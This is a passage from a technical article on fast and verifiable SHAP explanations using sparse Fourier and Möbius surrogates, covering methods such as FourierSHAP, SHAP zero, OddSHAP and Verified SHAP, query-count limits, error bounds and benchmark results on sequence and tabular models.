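where |K| is the number of substitutions. A random sequence contains all the substitutions in K with probability 1/q^|K|, so K contributes M(K)/q^|K| to the average output when no sites are fixed. Fixing any site in K at its original letter rules out the whole set and removes this contribution. The sites in K share the loss equally, which explains the division by |K| and the minus sign.

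We can check this on the running example at (0,0), with q = 2. Its Möbius terms are −2 for changing x₁, −4 for changing x₂ and 8 for changing both. The SHAP value of x₁ is −(−2/2 + 8/8) = 0, and that of x₂ is −(−4/2 + 8/8) = 1.

The same terms give interaction values. Tsui and colleagues use Faith-Shap, an extension of SHAP that assigns values to groups of features as well as single ones. If it includes interactions of every order present in the model, the value of a group T is

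(−1)^|T| × Σ over K that change every site in T of M(K) / q^|K|

At (0,0), this gives −1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 2 for the pair. These are the values of the model's Fourier terms at that input.

With a uniform background, the SHAP values don't require the Möbius step. Averaging a wave over all 20 letters at a missing site gives zero, just as averaging over 0 and 1 does. We can therefore evaluate each Fourier term at the explained protein and divide it equally among its sites. The Möbius terms are still useful because they describe individual substitutions, which a biologist can compare with measurements.

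Converting to Möbius terms takes time proportional to s²(2q)^ℓ, where ℓ is the largest number of sites in any recovered term. This time doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, and Tsui and colleagues describe each further explanation as needing almost no extra computation. However, the conversion time rises steeply with ℓ. For DNA (q = 4), (2q)^ℓ is 64 for pairs of sites and about 33,000 for groups of five. For proteins (q = 20), it is 1,600 for pairs and about 100 million for groups of five. The conversion is therefore fast for proteins only if the recovered interactions involve few sites.

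### Starting afresh for each input

Explaining a single prediction may not require the whole model. Most SHAP estimators, such as KernelSHAP, work on one input at a time and evaluate v for a sample of masks, where a mask records which features keep their values.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) improves on KernelSHAP by using the symmetry between each order in which features can join and its reverse. If feature i joins after the set S in one order, it joins after all the other features outside S in the reverse. If v always has the same value for a set and its complement (the features outside the set), whatever i adds in one order it subtracts in the reverse, so its SHAP value is zero. In general, SHAP values depend only on the differences in v between complementary sets.

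In the running example at (0,0), v is 0 for the empty set, −1 for {1}, 0 for {2} and 1 for {1,2}. So v is 1 higher for the full set than for the empty set, and 1 higher for {2} than for {1}. The SHAP value of x₂ is the average of these differences, (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For x₁, the second difference has the opposite sign, so the SHAP value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

If we write v as a Fourier expansion over masks, the terms with an even number of features cancel in the same way. The pairwise term 2χ₁₂ still affects both SHAP values in the formula for a uniform background, because that formula expands the model over its inputs, while the expansion over masks describes how v changes as features are kept or removed for one input.

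The OddSHAP estimator uses this result as follows:

1. Sample masks in complementary pairs and evaluate v for each.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results, expand the trees into Fourier terms, and keep the largest terms with an odd number of features.
3. Estimate the coefficients of those terms and all single-feature terms by weighted regression, then convert them into SHAP values.

With 101 features and 11,126 masks, the default settings keep about 1,000 interaction terms. In the tests on tabular data, each evaluation of v averaged the model's output over 50 background rows, so one explanation of this size used more than 550,000 model outputs.

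OddSHAP uses the trees only to choose the terms. As the number of masks grows, it converges to the exact SHAP values even if the model is not sparse. A sparse surrogate doesn't converge in this way, because any part of the model it can't represent remains as error. FourierSHAP had the worst average rank in Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison, but they applied it to sampled masks for one input at a time, which removes its main advantage.

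The comparison also included LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, and a fractional factorial design, a fixed pattern of masks that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. The table shows the mean squared error of the SHAP values, in millionths, with about 100 masks per feature.

| Task and model | Features | OddSHAP | LeverageSHAP | Fractional factorial design |
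| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House prices, boosted trees | 15 | 0.51 | 340 | 1.8 |
| Cancer diagnosis, boosted trees | 30 | 4.2 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Film reviews, neural network | 14 | 46 | 77 | 1,600 |
| Photographs, neural network | 16 | 13 | 35 | 530 |

The design is accurate for the tree models but poor for the neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions of order five and above were largely negligible in the trees but not in the networks. An assumption about interaction order that suits a boosted credit model may therefore fail for a neural network, though these two networks classified text and images, not tabular data.

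*SPEX* applies sparse recovery to masked copies of a single language-model input. Its successor, ProxySPEX, finds the terms by fitting boosted trees and expanding them. OddSHAP reuses this step.

All these methods choose their masks without using earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose each new pair of masks. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for untried masks and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. It then evaluates the pair that should reduce the uncertainty about the SHAP values the most.

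On a benchmark of 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, Rundel and colleagues' method had a lower pooled error than its six competitors at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy. Its extra calculation is worthwhile when evaluations are slow. When each evaluation took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner, but from a tenth of a second upwards, Rundel and colleagues' method gave better results in the same total time.

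With 111 features and 2,048 evaluations, choosing the masks and fitting the model took about a minute per applicant. Explaining 1,000 applicants one after another would take about 17 hours, plus the time for the evaluations, and none of the work for one applicant could be reused for the next. FourierSHAP and SHAP zero reuse the same recovered terms for every applicant or protein, so they suit large batches if the model is close to sparse.

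### How few queries could be enough?

Better algorithms can reduce the number of queries only so far. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) derive limits by treating an explanation as a message that the analyst must decode from the model's outputs, then comparing the information in the message with the information each output can carry.

Suppose an explanation names the 5 features out of 80 that affect a prediction. There are about 24 million possible sets of five, so identifying the right one takes log₂(24 million), or about 24.5 bits. In their main example, the output is a weighted sum of the features kept plus random noise, and one query provides at most

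½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. If the signal's variance is 63 times the noise's, this is 3 bits, so the analyst needs at least nine queries. If all 80 features matter and the analyst wants to place each weight in one of 100 intervals, the message contains about 530 bits and takes at least 178 queries.

In general, the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to k·log(d/k) when k of the d features are relevant, and to d when every feature matters. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the analyst asks for more information than the queries can provide, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, even for a method that has unlimited computing power and adapts its queries. Above the minimum number of queries, an exhaustive search over all sets of k features succeeds with probability approaching 1.

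Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical limit. In a simulation with 12 features, two of them relevant, exhaustive search began to succeed close to that limit. Lasso regression, which favours sparse answers as LIME does, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, the closest match to KernelSHAP, needed the most. In another experiment, with 300 queries about an image, the recovered explanation was accurate when the image had far fewer than 150 segments, but its accuracy collapsed as the number of segments approached 300. Splitting income into finer bands would have a similar effect on a table, because each band becomes another feature to estimate.

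These limits depend on the noise. Most credit and protein models return the same output for the same input, so the "noise" is mainly the part of the model that a weighted sum can't express. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this part as random, which they describe as a worst case for how much information a query carries. A query could carry more, so the limit for a deterministic model with interactions is less certain than the theorem implies. Sparse recovery takes advantage of this by treating interactions as terms to find.

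The same counting applies to those terms. Choosing 100 terms from the 2⁸⁰ possible ones takes about 7,500 bits. If no term has more than three features, choosing from the 85,401 candidates takes about 1,100 bits. At 3 bits per query, the minimum number of queries falls from about 2,500 to about 370. The information needed grows roughly as n·k for arbitrary terms and as k·d·log n for terms with at most d features. The algorithm that FourierSHAP uses has the same growth rates, so if each query carries a limited number of bits, a better algorithm could improve on its constant factors but not much on its growth.

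## How does sparsity make an explanation checkable?

A sparse surrogate predicts the model's output for every input, so an analyst can check it by querying the model on new inputs and comparing the outputs with the surrogate's predictions. The analyst relies on the model's sparsity to find the surrogate, but the check works even if the model isn't sparse.

A recovery algorithm may return a short list of terms even for a model as dense as the coin-toss classifier described earlier. When the analyst tests that list as a surrogate on new queries, it will do little or no better than always predicting the average, so the analyst will know not to use it.

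For models that aren't sparse, the recovery algorithm that Gorji and colleagues use produces a surrogate whose squared error is guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of the error of the best k-term approximation. The analyst can't calculate this bound, because it depends on all the model's coefficients, but can measure the surrogate's error directly by querying the model on new inputs.

A list of SHAP values can't be checked this way because it contains no predictions for other inputs. Gorji and colleagues needed reference values to measure how accurate their SHAP values were, so they ran KernelSHAP with more and more sampled subsets until the results stopped changing.

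A lender could publish a surrogate with 2,000 terms, and anyone who can query the model could test the surrogate without repeating the recovery. The tester must choose the test inputs after the lender has fixed the surrogate, or the lender could fit the surrogate to them.

### From prediction errors to attribution errors

A surrogate that predicts outputs well also gives accurate SHAP values, and for a uniform background we can prove how accurate. Let e be the model minus the surrogate, and let e_S be its Fourier coefficients. SHAP values are linear, so the errors in the surrogate's SHAP values are the SHAP values of e. Each term splits equally among its features, so the error for feature i at input x is

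Σ over S containing i of e_S χ_S(x) / |S|

By Parseval's identity, the average square of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients. The average square of this error over all inputs is therefore the sum of e_S²/|S|² over the sets S that contain i. When we add up the features, each set S appears |S| times, which gives

average of Σᵢ (error in φᵢ)² = Σ over non-empty S of e_S² / |S| ≤ Σ over all S of e_S²

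The right-hand side is the surrogate's mean squared error, which the analyst can estimate from fresh queries.

For example, if the model's output has a variance of 1 and the surrogate's R² is 0.98, the mean squared error is 0.02. The attribution errors at one input form a vector, and the root-mean-square Euclidean length of this vector over all inputs is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. If an error of that size were spread equally over 80 features, each SHAP value would be off by about 0.016.

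The running example, −χ₁ + 2χ₁₂, shows how the error depends on which term is missing. Its variance is 5.

| Surrogate | Missing term | Mean squared error | R² | Sum of squared attribution errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2χ₁₂ | −χ₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −χ₁ | 2χ₁₂ | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

The attribution error in the top row equals the bound because the missing term has only one feature. In the bottom row, the error is half the bound because two features share the missing term.

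This sharing also shrinks the SHAP values. If all of a model's variance came from three-feature terms, the squared SHAP values would add up to only a third of that variance on average. An error equal to 2% of the output variance would then be 6% of the squared SHAP total, so an R² of 0.98 for the outputs would guarantee only 0.94 for the SHAP values.

The surrogate also predicts how the model's output changes when a feature switches, which SHAP values alone can't do if features interact. Switching feature i reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so the root-mean-square error of the predicted change can be up to twice the surrogate's own. If the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.02, the root-mean-square error of the predicted change is at most 0.28.

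The guarantee extends beyond uniform backgrounds. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the same inequality for conditional SHAP values under any data distribution. Conditional and interventional values are equal when features are independent, so the inequality also covers interventional values for any background with independent features, provided the test inputs come from that same background.

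### How many fresh queries are enough?

The analyst measures the error on a sample, which may make the surrogate look better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. If the analyst draws m test inputs independently and no squared error can exceed 1, the probability that the true mean squared error exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most

exp(−2mt²)

Setting this probability to 1% gives t = √(ln 100 / 2m), which is about 0.015 for 10,000 queries. If the measured error is 0.02, the true error is below about 0.035 with 99% confidence. The bound on the attribution error then rises from 0.14 to 0.19.

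The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so 10,000 queries give the same margin for 236 features as for 13. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. An analyst who tests ten surrogates on the same queries and reports the best one needs a slightly wider margin, about 0.019, because one of the ten may look good by luck.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a guaranteed limit on the squared error, which a sample can't provide. For a model that returns probabilities, the analyst can calculate a limit because the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the surrogate's output can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. If the squared error could be as large as 4, the margin would be four times wider than with a limit of 1.

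If a model's output has no known maximum, as with the running times in SGEMM, the analyst can still estimate how often large errors occur. If none of 10,000 fresh queries has an error above 0.5, the analyst can be 99% confident that fewer than one input in 2,000 has such an error.

### One applicant and any background

A refused applicant cares about the error in their own explanation, not the average error over all inputs. We can bound the error for one input and any background by writing the SHAP value of feature i as an average over random feature orders and random background rows. For each order and row, we construct two hybrid inputs. The first uses the applicant's values for feature i and every feature before it in the order, and the background row's values for the rest. The second is the same except that feature i also takes its value from the background row. The SHAP value is the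 average of the model's output for the first hybrid minus its output for the second.

Applying this to e gives

error in φᵢ = average of [ e(hybrid with i) − e(hybrid without i) ]

and therefore

|error in φᵢ| ≤ average of |e(hybrid with i)| + average of |e(hybrid without i)|

An analyst can estimate both averages by generating hybrids, querying the model on them and subtracting the surrogate's predictions. If the averages are 0.03 and 0.02, the SHAP value is off by at most 0.05, apart from sampling error.

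This bound does not account for cancellation between the two errors. Suppose we explain the running example at (0,0) using the surrogate 2χ₁₂ and a background of (0,1) and (1,1) in equal numbers. The true SHAP value of x₁ is −1 and the surrogate's is 0, so the error is 1. The surrogate is off by 1 at every input, so the bound gives 1 + 1 = 2. The bound is too large here because half the background rows share the applicant's value of x₁, and for those rows the two hybrids are identical and their errors cancel. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) proves a related worst-case bound based on errors in the value function v. Only an adversarial pattern of errors reaches that bound, and if the errors are spread out, their effect on SHAP values is small on average.

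The analyst can also average the signed differences to estimate the error in the surrogate's SHAP value, then add that estimate to the value to correct it. If the surrogate is accurate on the hybrids, its errors vary much less than the model's outputs, so the correction needs fewer queries than estimating the SHAP value from scratch.

The analyst can get hybrids for every feature from one random order by changing the background row into the applicant's one feature at a time. With 80 features, this takes 81 queries, so 100 orders take 8,100. That is practical for a disputed decision, but doing it for every applicant would defeat the purpose of a reusable surrogate.

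### Which inputs should the test use?

Testing a surrogate on real data can badly mislead when features are correlated. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example in which x₁ and x₂ are almost the same, like two credit agencies' scores for one person. Each is the sum of a shared quantity with a variance of 1 and a little independent noise. The model returns x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A surrogate that returns 2x₁ + x₃ gives nearly the same answers on real rows, even though it ignores x₂.

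If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and x₃ has a variance of 1, the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.02 and its R² is above 0.99. But its interventional SHAP value for x₁ is twice the model's, and its value for x₂ is always zero. The root-mean-square length of the error vector is 1.4, ten times the limit of 0.14 that would apply if the features were independent. The error in the conditional SHAP values is still within that limit.

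Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of dependence, the error in interventional values can be any multiple of the error on real data. Testing on real rows is therefore not enough, whatever fixed safety margin is used. In the example, testing on hybrid rows would reveal the problem, because the surrogate's mean squared error is about 2 instead of 0.02 when x₁ and x₂ come from different people.

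The proportions of different hybrids matter too. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove a bound for interventional values that uses hybrids of two random rows, with each feature taken from one row or the other by coin toss. The limit on a feature's attribution error is the root-mean-square prediction error on these hybrids multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of features. For SHAP, this factor is about 15 with 13 features and 28 billion with 80.

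The factor is so large because coin tosses nearly always take about half the features from each row. With 80 features, more than 99% of these hybrids take between 27 and 53 from the applicant. But in a random order, a feature is equally likely to be in any position, so about two-thirds of SHAP's weight falls outside that range. Hybrids built from random orders avoid the problem, and the bound for a single applicant doesn't include this factor.

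In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues measure each surrogate's R² on 10,000 random masks of a text. In a long text, such masks almost never keep nearly all the words, so the test provides little evidence of the surrogate's accuracy on versions close to the original. Each surrogate also covers only one input, so a good result for one text doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

For models of whole datasets, Gorji and colleagues compute R² on uniformly random binary inputs. In the Entacmaea data, every such input is a real variant. In the one-hot GB1 encoding, a typical random input has about ten amino acids at each site, and only 160,000 of the 2⁸⁰ possible inputs describe a protein, so a random test set almost certainly contains none of them. For avGFP, a random input has mutations at about 118 of the 236 sites, so the test set consists mostly of proteins that would be very unlikely to glow.

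A uniform test on GB1 also gives the wrong weight to parts of the model. Suppose one leaf of a tree applies to proteins that have none of six particular amino acids at site 39. Of the 160,000 variants, 70% reach this leaf, but only one in 64 random binary inputs does. The test therefore gives an error at this leaf about 1/45 of the weight it should have.

The uniform test is still correct for SHAP values with a uniform background over the 80 columns, because those values average over the same impossible inputs. For predictions about real GB1 variants, the analyst can query all 160,000 and avoid sampling error altogether. Other purposes need other test inputs:

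| What the surrogate is for | Test inputs |
| --- | --- |
| SHAP values with a uniform background over binary features | each feature 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| SHAP values with a uniform background over amino acids | one random amino acid at each site |
| Interventional SHAP values for one applicant | hybrids of the applicant and background rows, built from random orders |
| Conditional SHAP values | fresh rows from the data distribution |
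| Predictions for real cases | real cases that played no part in fitting the surrogate |
| The effect of a mutation | pairs of sequences that differ only in that mutation |

### Rare inputs, failed tests and access

Even with the right distribution, a small average error can hide large errors on a few inputs. With a mean squared error of 0.02, up to 8% of inputs can have an attribution error vector longer than 0.5.

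The problem is worse when the interesting inputs are rare. In the antibody data described earlier, only 81 of 65,536 variants detectably bound influenza B. Suppose a model returns 1 for those variants and 0 for the rest. A surrogate that always returns 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0012, but its R² is about zero. The margin of 0.015 from Hoeffding's inequality is about twelve times the variance of the model's output, so a test with 10,000 queries can't guarantee a useful R² for any surrogate. Only about 12 of those queries would be binding variants. The analyst should test the binding variants separately or query every variant, which is feasible here.

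A failed test shows that the surrogate doesn't reproduce the model, but not why. The model may have too many terms, or the analyst may have set k too low or lost terms to collisions. The model might also be sparse only in Möbius terms, or only in log-odds. The analyst can check each possibility, ideally with new test queries each time.

A failed test doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong, either. Suppose a model is a single term containing all 80 features, with a coefficient of 1. A surrogate that always returns 0 has an R² of zero, but its SHAP values are nearly right, because each of the model's SHAP values is only 1/80 or −1/80. You can learn almost nothing about this model's outputs from even its exact SHAP values.

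All these tests require unrestricted access to the model that makes the decisions, which an auditor with only refusal letters doesn't have. If the lender chose the test inputs, it could pick ones on which its surrogate does well.

### Guarantees without sparsity

Someone with access to a model's internals can sometimes get a firmer guarantee without a sparse surrogate. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute provable upper and lower bounds on each SHAP value of a neural network by adapting methods for proving that a network's output stays within a safe range.

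These methods work through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), and a and b are both between 0 and 1, then 2a − b is between −1 and 2, and the neuron's output is between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the network's output for every input in the given range. Verified SHAP uses a more precise version that tracks linear functions as well as intervals.

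Suppose the calculation proves that adding income to any set of features changes v by between −1 and 3. Income's SHAP value is a weighted average of these changes, so it is in the same range. The algorithm then separates the sets that contain debts from those that don't, and each group has half the weight. If the change is between 2 and 3 with debts and between −1 and 0 without, the SHAP value is between 0.5 and 1.5. Further splits narrow the range until the limits meet or time runs out.

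A group needs no more splitting once the change is the same for every set in it. In a linear model, this is true from the start. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a few splits may be enough if only a few pieces matter.

The table gives median times per explanation on one graphics processor, with a background of 100 rows. "Within 10%" means the midpoint between the limits differs from the true SHAP value by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than 600 seconds.

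| Dataset | Features | Trying every subset | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | – | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – |

Exact values were feasible for up to 25 features. Limits within 10% are much less informative when there are many features. If the 60 features in the sonar data contributed equally to the output, each would account for 1.7%, so a margin of 10% often couldn't establish whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. On one sonar input, 400 seconds of computation reduced the margin to 1.13%. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the method couldn't produce tight limits.

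The networks were small. The German credit network had eight hidden neurons, and the largest in the table had three layers of 64. However, size may matter less than how complicated the learned function is. On the mushroom data, in networks with up to 32,768 hidden neurons, the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Boetius and colleagues also found that the width of the initial limits predicts well how much splitting a network will need, so users can recognize early when it will need too much to be practical.

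These limits are certain, whereas a test on fresh queries gives a confidence level. But they apply only to one input and one background.

Certified computation can handle far more features if the model has a suitable structure. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose value function is a product with one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. The Cox model, which doctors use to predict survival, is one example. Suppose smoking doubles a patient's risk and high blood pressure triples it. The relative risk is 1 with neither, 2 with smoking, 3 with high blood pressure and 6 with both. The SHAP value of smoking is the average of the risk it adds without and with high blood pressure, which is [(2 − 1) + (6 − 3)]/2 = 2.

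With many features, an integral replaces the sum over subsets. If each of the other features is present with probability t, the expected factor for feature j is 1 − t + t·uⱼ, where uⱼ is its factor when present. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the correct SHAP weights:

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ [ product over j ≠ i of (1 − t + t·uⱼ) ] dt

For smoking, this is (2 − 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2, as before. With n features, the expression inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so evaluating it at n/2 (rounded up) well-chosen points gives the exact integral. Using fewer points introduces some error, but the algorithm can calculate a limit on that error from the factors and choose enough points in advance.

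On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation, while a tolerance of one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds. Mohammadi and colleagues guarantee only the accuracy of the integral, so floating-point rounding and the limited sample of background rows can still introduce error.

The calculation needs the model's factors, so someone who can only query the model can't apply it directly. It does work on a recovered sparse surrogate, because each Fourier term is a product of factors equal to 1 or −1. On the surrogate, it gives the same SHAP values as FourierSHAP.

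## How well has this worked on real models?

At NeurIPS 2025, Gorji and colleagues reported results for FourierSHAP on models of proteins and computer hardware, and Tsui and colleagues reported results for SHAP zero on three models of biological sequences. Both methods recover a sparse surrogate once and compute every SHAP value from it. Their success therefore depends on how well the surrogate reproduces the model and on whether it is used for enough explanations to justify the computation needed to recover it.

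### Recovering the four FourierSHAP models

Gorji and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on the Entacmaea and SGEMM data, random forests of various depths on GB1, and ensembles of ten boosted trees on avGFP. They then ran the recovery algorithm with increasing limits on the number of terms and measured R² on random binary inputs. R² rose with the number of terms, and for the tree models it eventually reached 1. Deeper trees needed more terms to reach the same R². Recovery time grows in proportion to the number of terms.

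Some of these models are easy cases. Entacmaea has only 8,192 possible inputs, so an analyst could query them all and skip sparse recovery. The avGFP models have 236 features but few Fourier terms. They are built with CatBoost, which by default uses the same split across each level of a tree, so a tree of depth 5 depends on at most five features and has at most 2⁵ = 32 terms. Ten such trees have at most 320 terms, while a credit model with a thousand could have 32,000. The SGEMM network is a harder test because it has about a trillion possible inputs and its structure doesn't limit the number of terms.

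For GB1, almost none of the random test inputs correspond to a protein. Gorji and colleagues don't report R² on the 160,000 real variants, although querying a forest that many times takes little compute.

### Are the SHAP values right?

Gorji and colleagues computed exact SHAP values for ten Entacmaea variants from the full formula, using ten background rows. FourierSHAP and KernelSHAP both matched these values.

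For the larger datasets, the reference was KernelSHAP with enough samples for its values to converge. On GB1, values from the default number of samples matched those from ten times as many with an R² of 0.999. FourierSHAP used the same background, so agreement with the KernelSHAP values is good evidence of its accuracy. The comparison also tests the surrogate on hybrids of the explained input and background rows, which are more relevant than random inputs.

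FastSHAP and DeepLIFT are also fast once they are set up. At similar speeds, FourierSHAP was more accurate than FastSHAP in three of the four settings. Training one FastSHAP network for one background took between 2 minutes and about 4 hours, and Gorji and colleagues report that recovering the Fourier terms took considerably less time. DeepLIFT needs access to a neural network's internals because it passes contributions backwards through the layers. On the two neural networks, FourierSHAP was more accurate than DeepLIFT and 10 to 100 times faster, although it only queried the model.

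### What the speedups measure

The headline result is that FourierSHAP was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, a version of KernelSHAP that needs fewer queries. Gorji and colleagues also give absolute times for KernelSHAP and FourierSHAP on the SGEMM network:

| Inputs explained | Background rows | KernelSHAP | FourierSHAP | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 35 s | 0.014 s | 2,500 |
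| 100 | 400 | 133 s | 0.057 s | 2,300 |
| 400 | 100 | 69 s | 0.053 s | 1,300 |
| 400 | 400 | 265 s | 0.213 s | 1,200 |

These times exclude the time spent recovering the Fourier terms, which happens once per model. In the last row, KernelSHAP takes about two-thirds of a second per explanation, so FourierSHAP makes up each hour of recovery after about 5,400 explanations. A lender explaining one disputed decision would save no time, but some companies need hundreds of millions of explanations, for example to understand how a model ranks posts in a feed. At the rates in the last row, 100 million explanations on one machine would take about two years with KernelSHAP and about 15 hours with FourierSHAP.

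Two details of the set-up favour FourierSHAP, though neither comes close to explaining a thousandfold speedup. FourierSHAP ran its sums on a graphics processor, while KernelSHAP used one only to evaluate the neural networks. KernelSHAP also ran at its default settings, which can be more accurate than necessary. On GB1, a tenth of the default samples gave an R² of 0.991 and cut the time from 19.5 seconds to 5.4, which would reduce FourierSHAP's advantage there by a factor of 3.6.

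### Where deeper trees reduce the advantage

If the analyst can read a tree model's file, the alternative to FourierSHAP is TreeSHAP, which is already fast and exact. Gorji and colleagues trained forests of 20 trees on all four datasets, with depths from 3 to 8, and explained 100 inputs against 100 background rows. FourierSHAP's values had an R² of at least 0.99 against TreeSHAP's. They differ slightly because FourierSHAP drops tiny terms.

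On Entacmaea and SGEMM, FourierSHAP was at least ten times faster than ordinary TreeSHAP at every tree depth. On GB1 and avGFP, it was much faster for shallow trees, but its advantage shrank as the trees got deeper. FourierSHAP was also faster in most settings than three accelerated versions of TreeSHAP, one of which runs on a graphics processor.

The decline occurs because deeper trees can produce many more Fourier terms. For 20 trees, increasing the depth from 3 to 8 raises the upper bound on Fourier terms by a factor of 1,024, from 1,280 to about 1.3 million, while the maximum number of leaves grows by a factor of only 32. Entacmaea has only 13 binary features, so it can have at most 8,192 terms, however deep the trees are.

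### SHAP zero on three sequence models

Tsui and colleagues chose models that biologists use. TIGER predicts how well a guide RNA will work in the gene-editing system CRISPR-Cas13d. inDelphi predicts how often a cell will shift the reading frame when it repairs a DNA cut. The reading frame is the grouping of DNA letters into threes that specifies a protein's amino acids. They applied Tranception, a protein language model with 700 million parameters, to ten sites of green fluorescent protein.

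| | TIGER | inDelphi | Tranception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 26 nucleotides | 40 nucleotides | 10 amino acids |
| Possible inputs | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Queries | about 4 million | about 6 million | about 800,000 |
| Surrogate's R² on 10,000 test samples | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Sequences explained | 1,038 | 134 | 200 |
| Correlation with KernelSHAP | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The query counts in the table come from the paper's formula, 9 × qᵇ × (n + 1), for n sites with q letters each. The parameter b sets the number of bins and was 7 for both models, so TIGER took 9 × 4⁷ × 27 ≈ 4.0 million queries and inDelphi took 9 × 4⁷ × 41 ≈ 6.0 million. The paper's discussion reverses these figures, giving 6 million for TIGER and 4 million for inDelphi.

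The R² values matter more than the correlations because they compare the surrogate with the model. Tsui and colleagues used the same 10,000 samples to tune the algorithm's noise threshold, but with so many samples this should inflate R² very little. If the samples are uniformly random, the inequality from the previous section limits the average squared length of the SHAP error vector to at most 3% of the output variance for Tranception and 45% for TIGER. The surrogate's SHAP values are therefore reliable for Tranception with this background, but the guarantee for TIGER is too weak to be much use.

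Tsui and colleagues argue that more queries can always compensate for a less sparse model. In their experiments, they set b as high as was practical. Raising b to 8 for TIGER would take about 16 million queries, and the result might still be far from matching the model.

None of these R² values measures how well the surrogate does on real sequences, which are what biologists want to explain. Checking this would have taken one extra query for each of TIGER's 1,038 held-out sequences.

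### Agreement with KernelSHAP

SHAP zero and KernelSHAP used different backgrounds, so their values would differ even if both were calculated perfectly. For TIGER and inDelphi, KernelSHAP used 30 training sequences as the background, and its values closely matched those from a background of 50 (R² above 0.97). SHAP zero gave every nucleotide equal weight. A correlation of 0.83 therefore reflects the surrogate's error, KernelSHAP's sampling error and their different backgrounds. Running KernelSHAP on the surrogate with the same 30 sequences would remove the difference between backgrounds, but Tsui and colleagues don't report such a test.

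The Tranception comparison is easier to interpret. Ten sites have only 1,024 subsets, fewer than KernelSHAP samples by default, so its sampling error should be negligible. The effect of the background is also visible in the average SHAP values that Tsui and colleagues list. These are some of the values for one site, which they number 4:

| Amino acid | SHAP zero | KernelSHAP | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
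| Leucine | 0.074 | 0.008 | 0.066 |
| Proline | −0.040 | −0.100 | 0.060 |
| Glutamate | −0.044 | −0.103 | 0.059 |
| Aspartate | −0.044 | −0.107 | 0.063 |

The two methods differ by nearly the same amount for all four amino acids, as expected from a change of background. After allowing for that difference, they agree to within about 0.007 here.

The inDelphi values differ in a less regular way. The average positive SHAP value for guanine at position 17 was 4.3 with KernelSHAP and 1.7 with SHAP zero. Both methods rank positions near the cut as most important, so a biologist would reach the same broad conclusion from either, but the sizes of individual attributions are much less certain.

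### How many sequences make it worthwhile?

Tsui and colleagues report amortised time per sequence, which is the total time, including recovery, divided by the number of sequences explained. SHAP-IQ, the other method in the comparison, estimates interactions for one sequence at a time.

| Model | SHAP zero | KernelSHAP | SHAP-IQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIGER | 6.5 s | 109 s | 2 hours |
| inDelphi | 40 min | 55 min | 37 hours |
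| Tranception | 5.2 min | 17.7 min | 38.1 min |

In amortised time per sequence, SHAP zero is 17 times faster than KernelSHAP for TIGER but only 1.4 times faster for inDelphi, mainly because the inDelphi dataset was small. SHAP zero's total time, which is its amortised time multiplied by the number of sequences, is nearly all spent on recovery. In that time, KernelSHAP could explain about 62 TIGER sequences, 98 inDelphi sequences or 59 Tranception sequences, so it is faster for anyone explaining fewer than that.

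SHAP zero matches SHAP-IQ's total runtime much sooner, after one sequence for TIGER and three for inDelphi. It compares less favourably with methods that use a network's internals. Tsui and colleagues estimate that SHAP zero becomes faster than DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, only when an analyst explains more than 25,000 TIGER sequences.

### Predicting laboratory measurements

Tsui and colleagues also used the recovered terms to predict experimental results for held-out sequences, and compared these predictions with those of two regressions. The linear regression gave each nucleotide at each position its own effect, and the pairwise regression added interactions between positions. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the measurements.

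| Predictor | TIGER, 1,038 sequences | inDelphi, 84 sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered terms | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Pairwise regression | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Linear regression | 0.44 | 0.37 |

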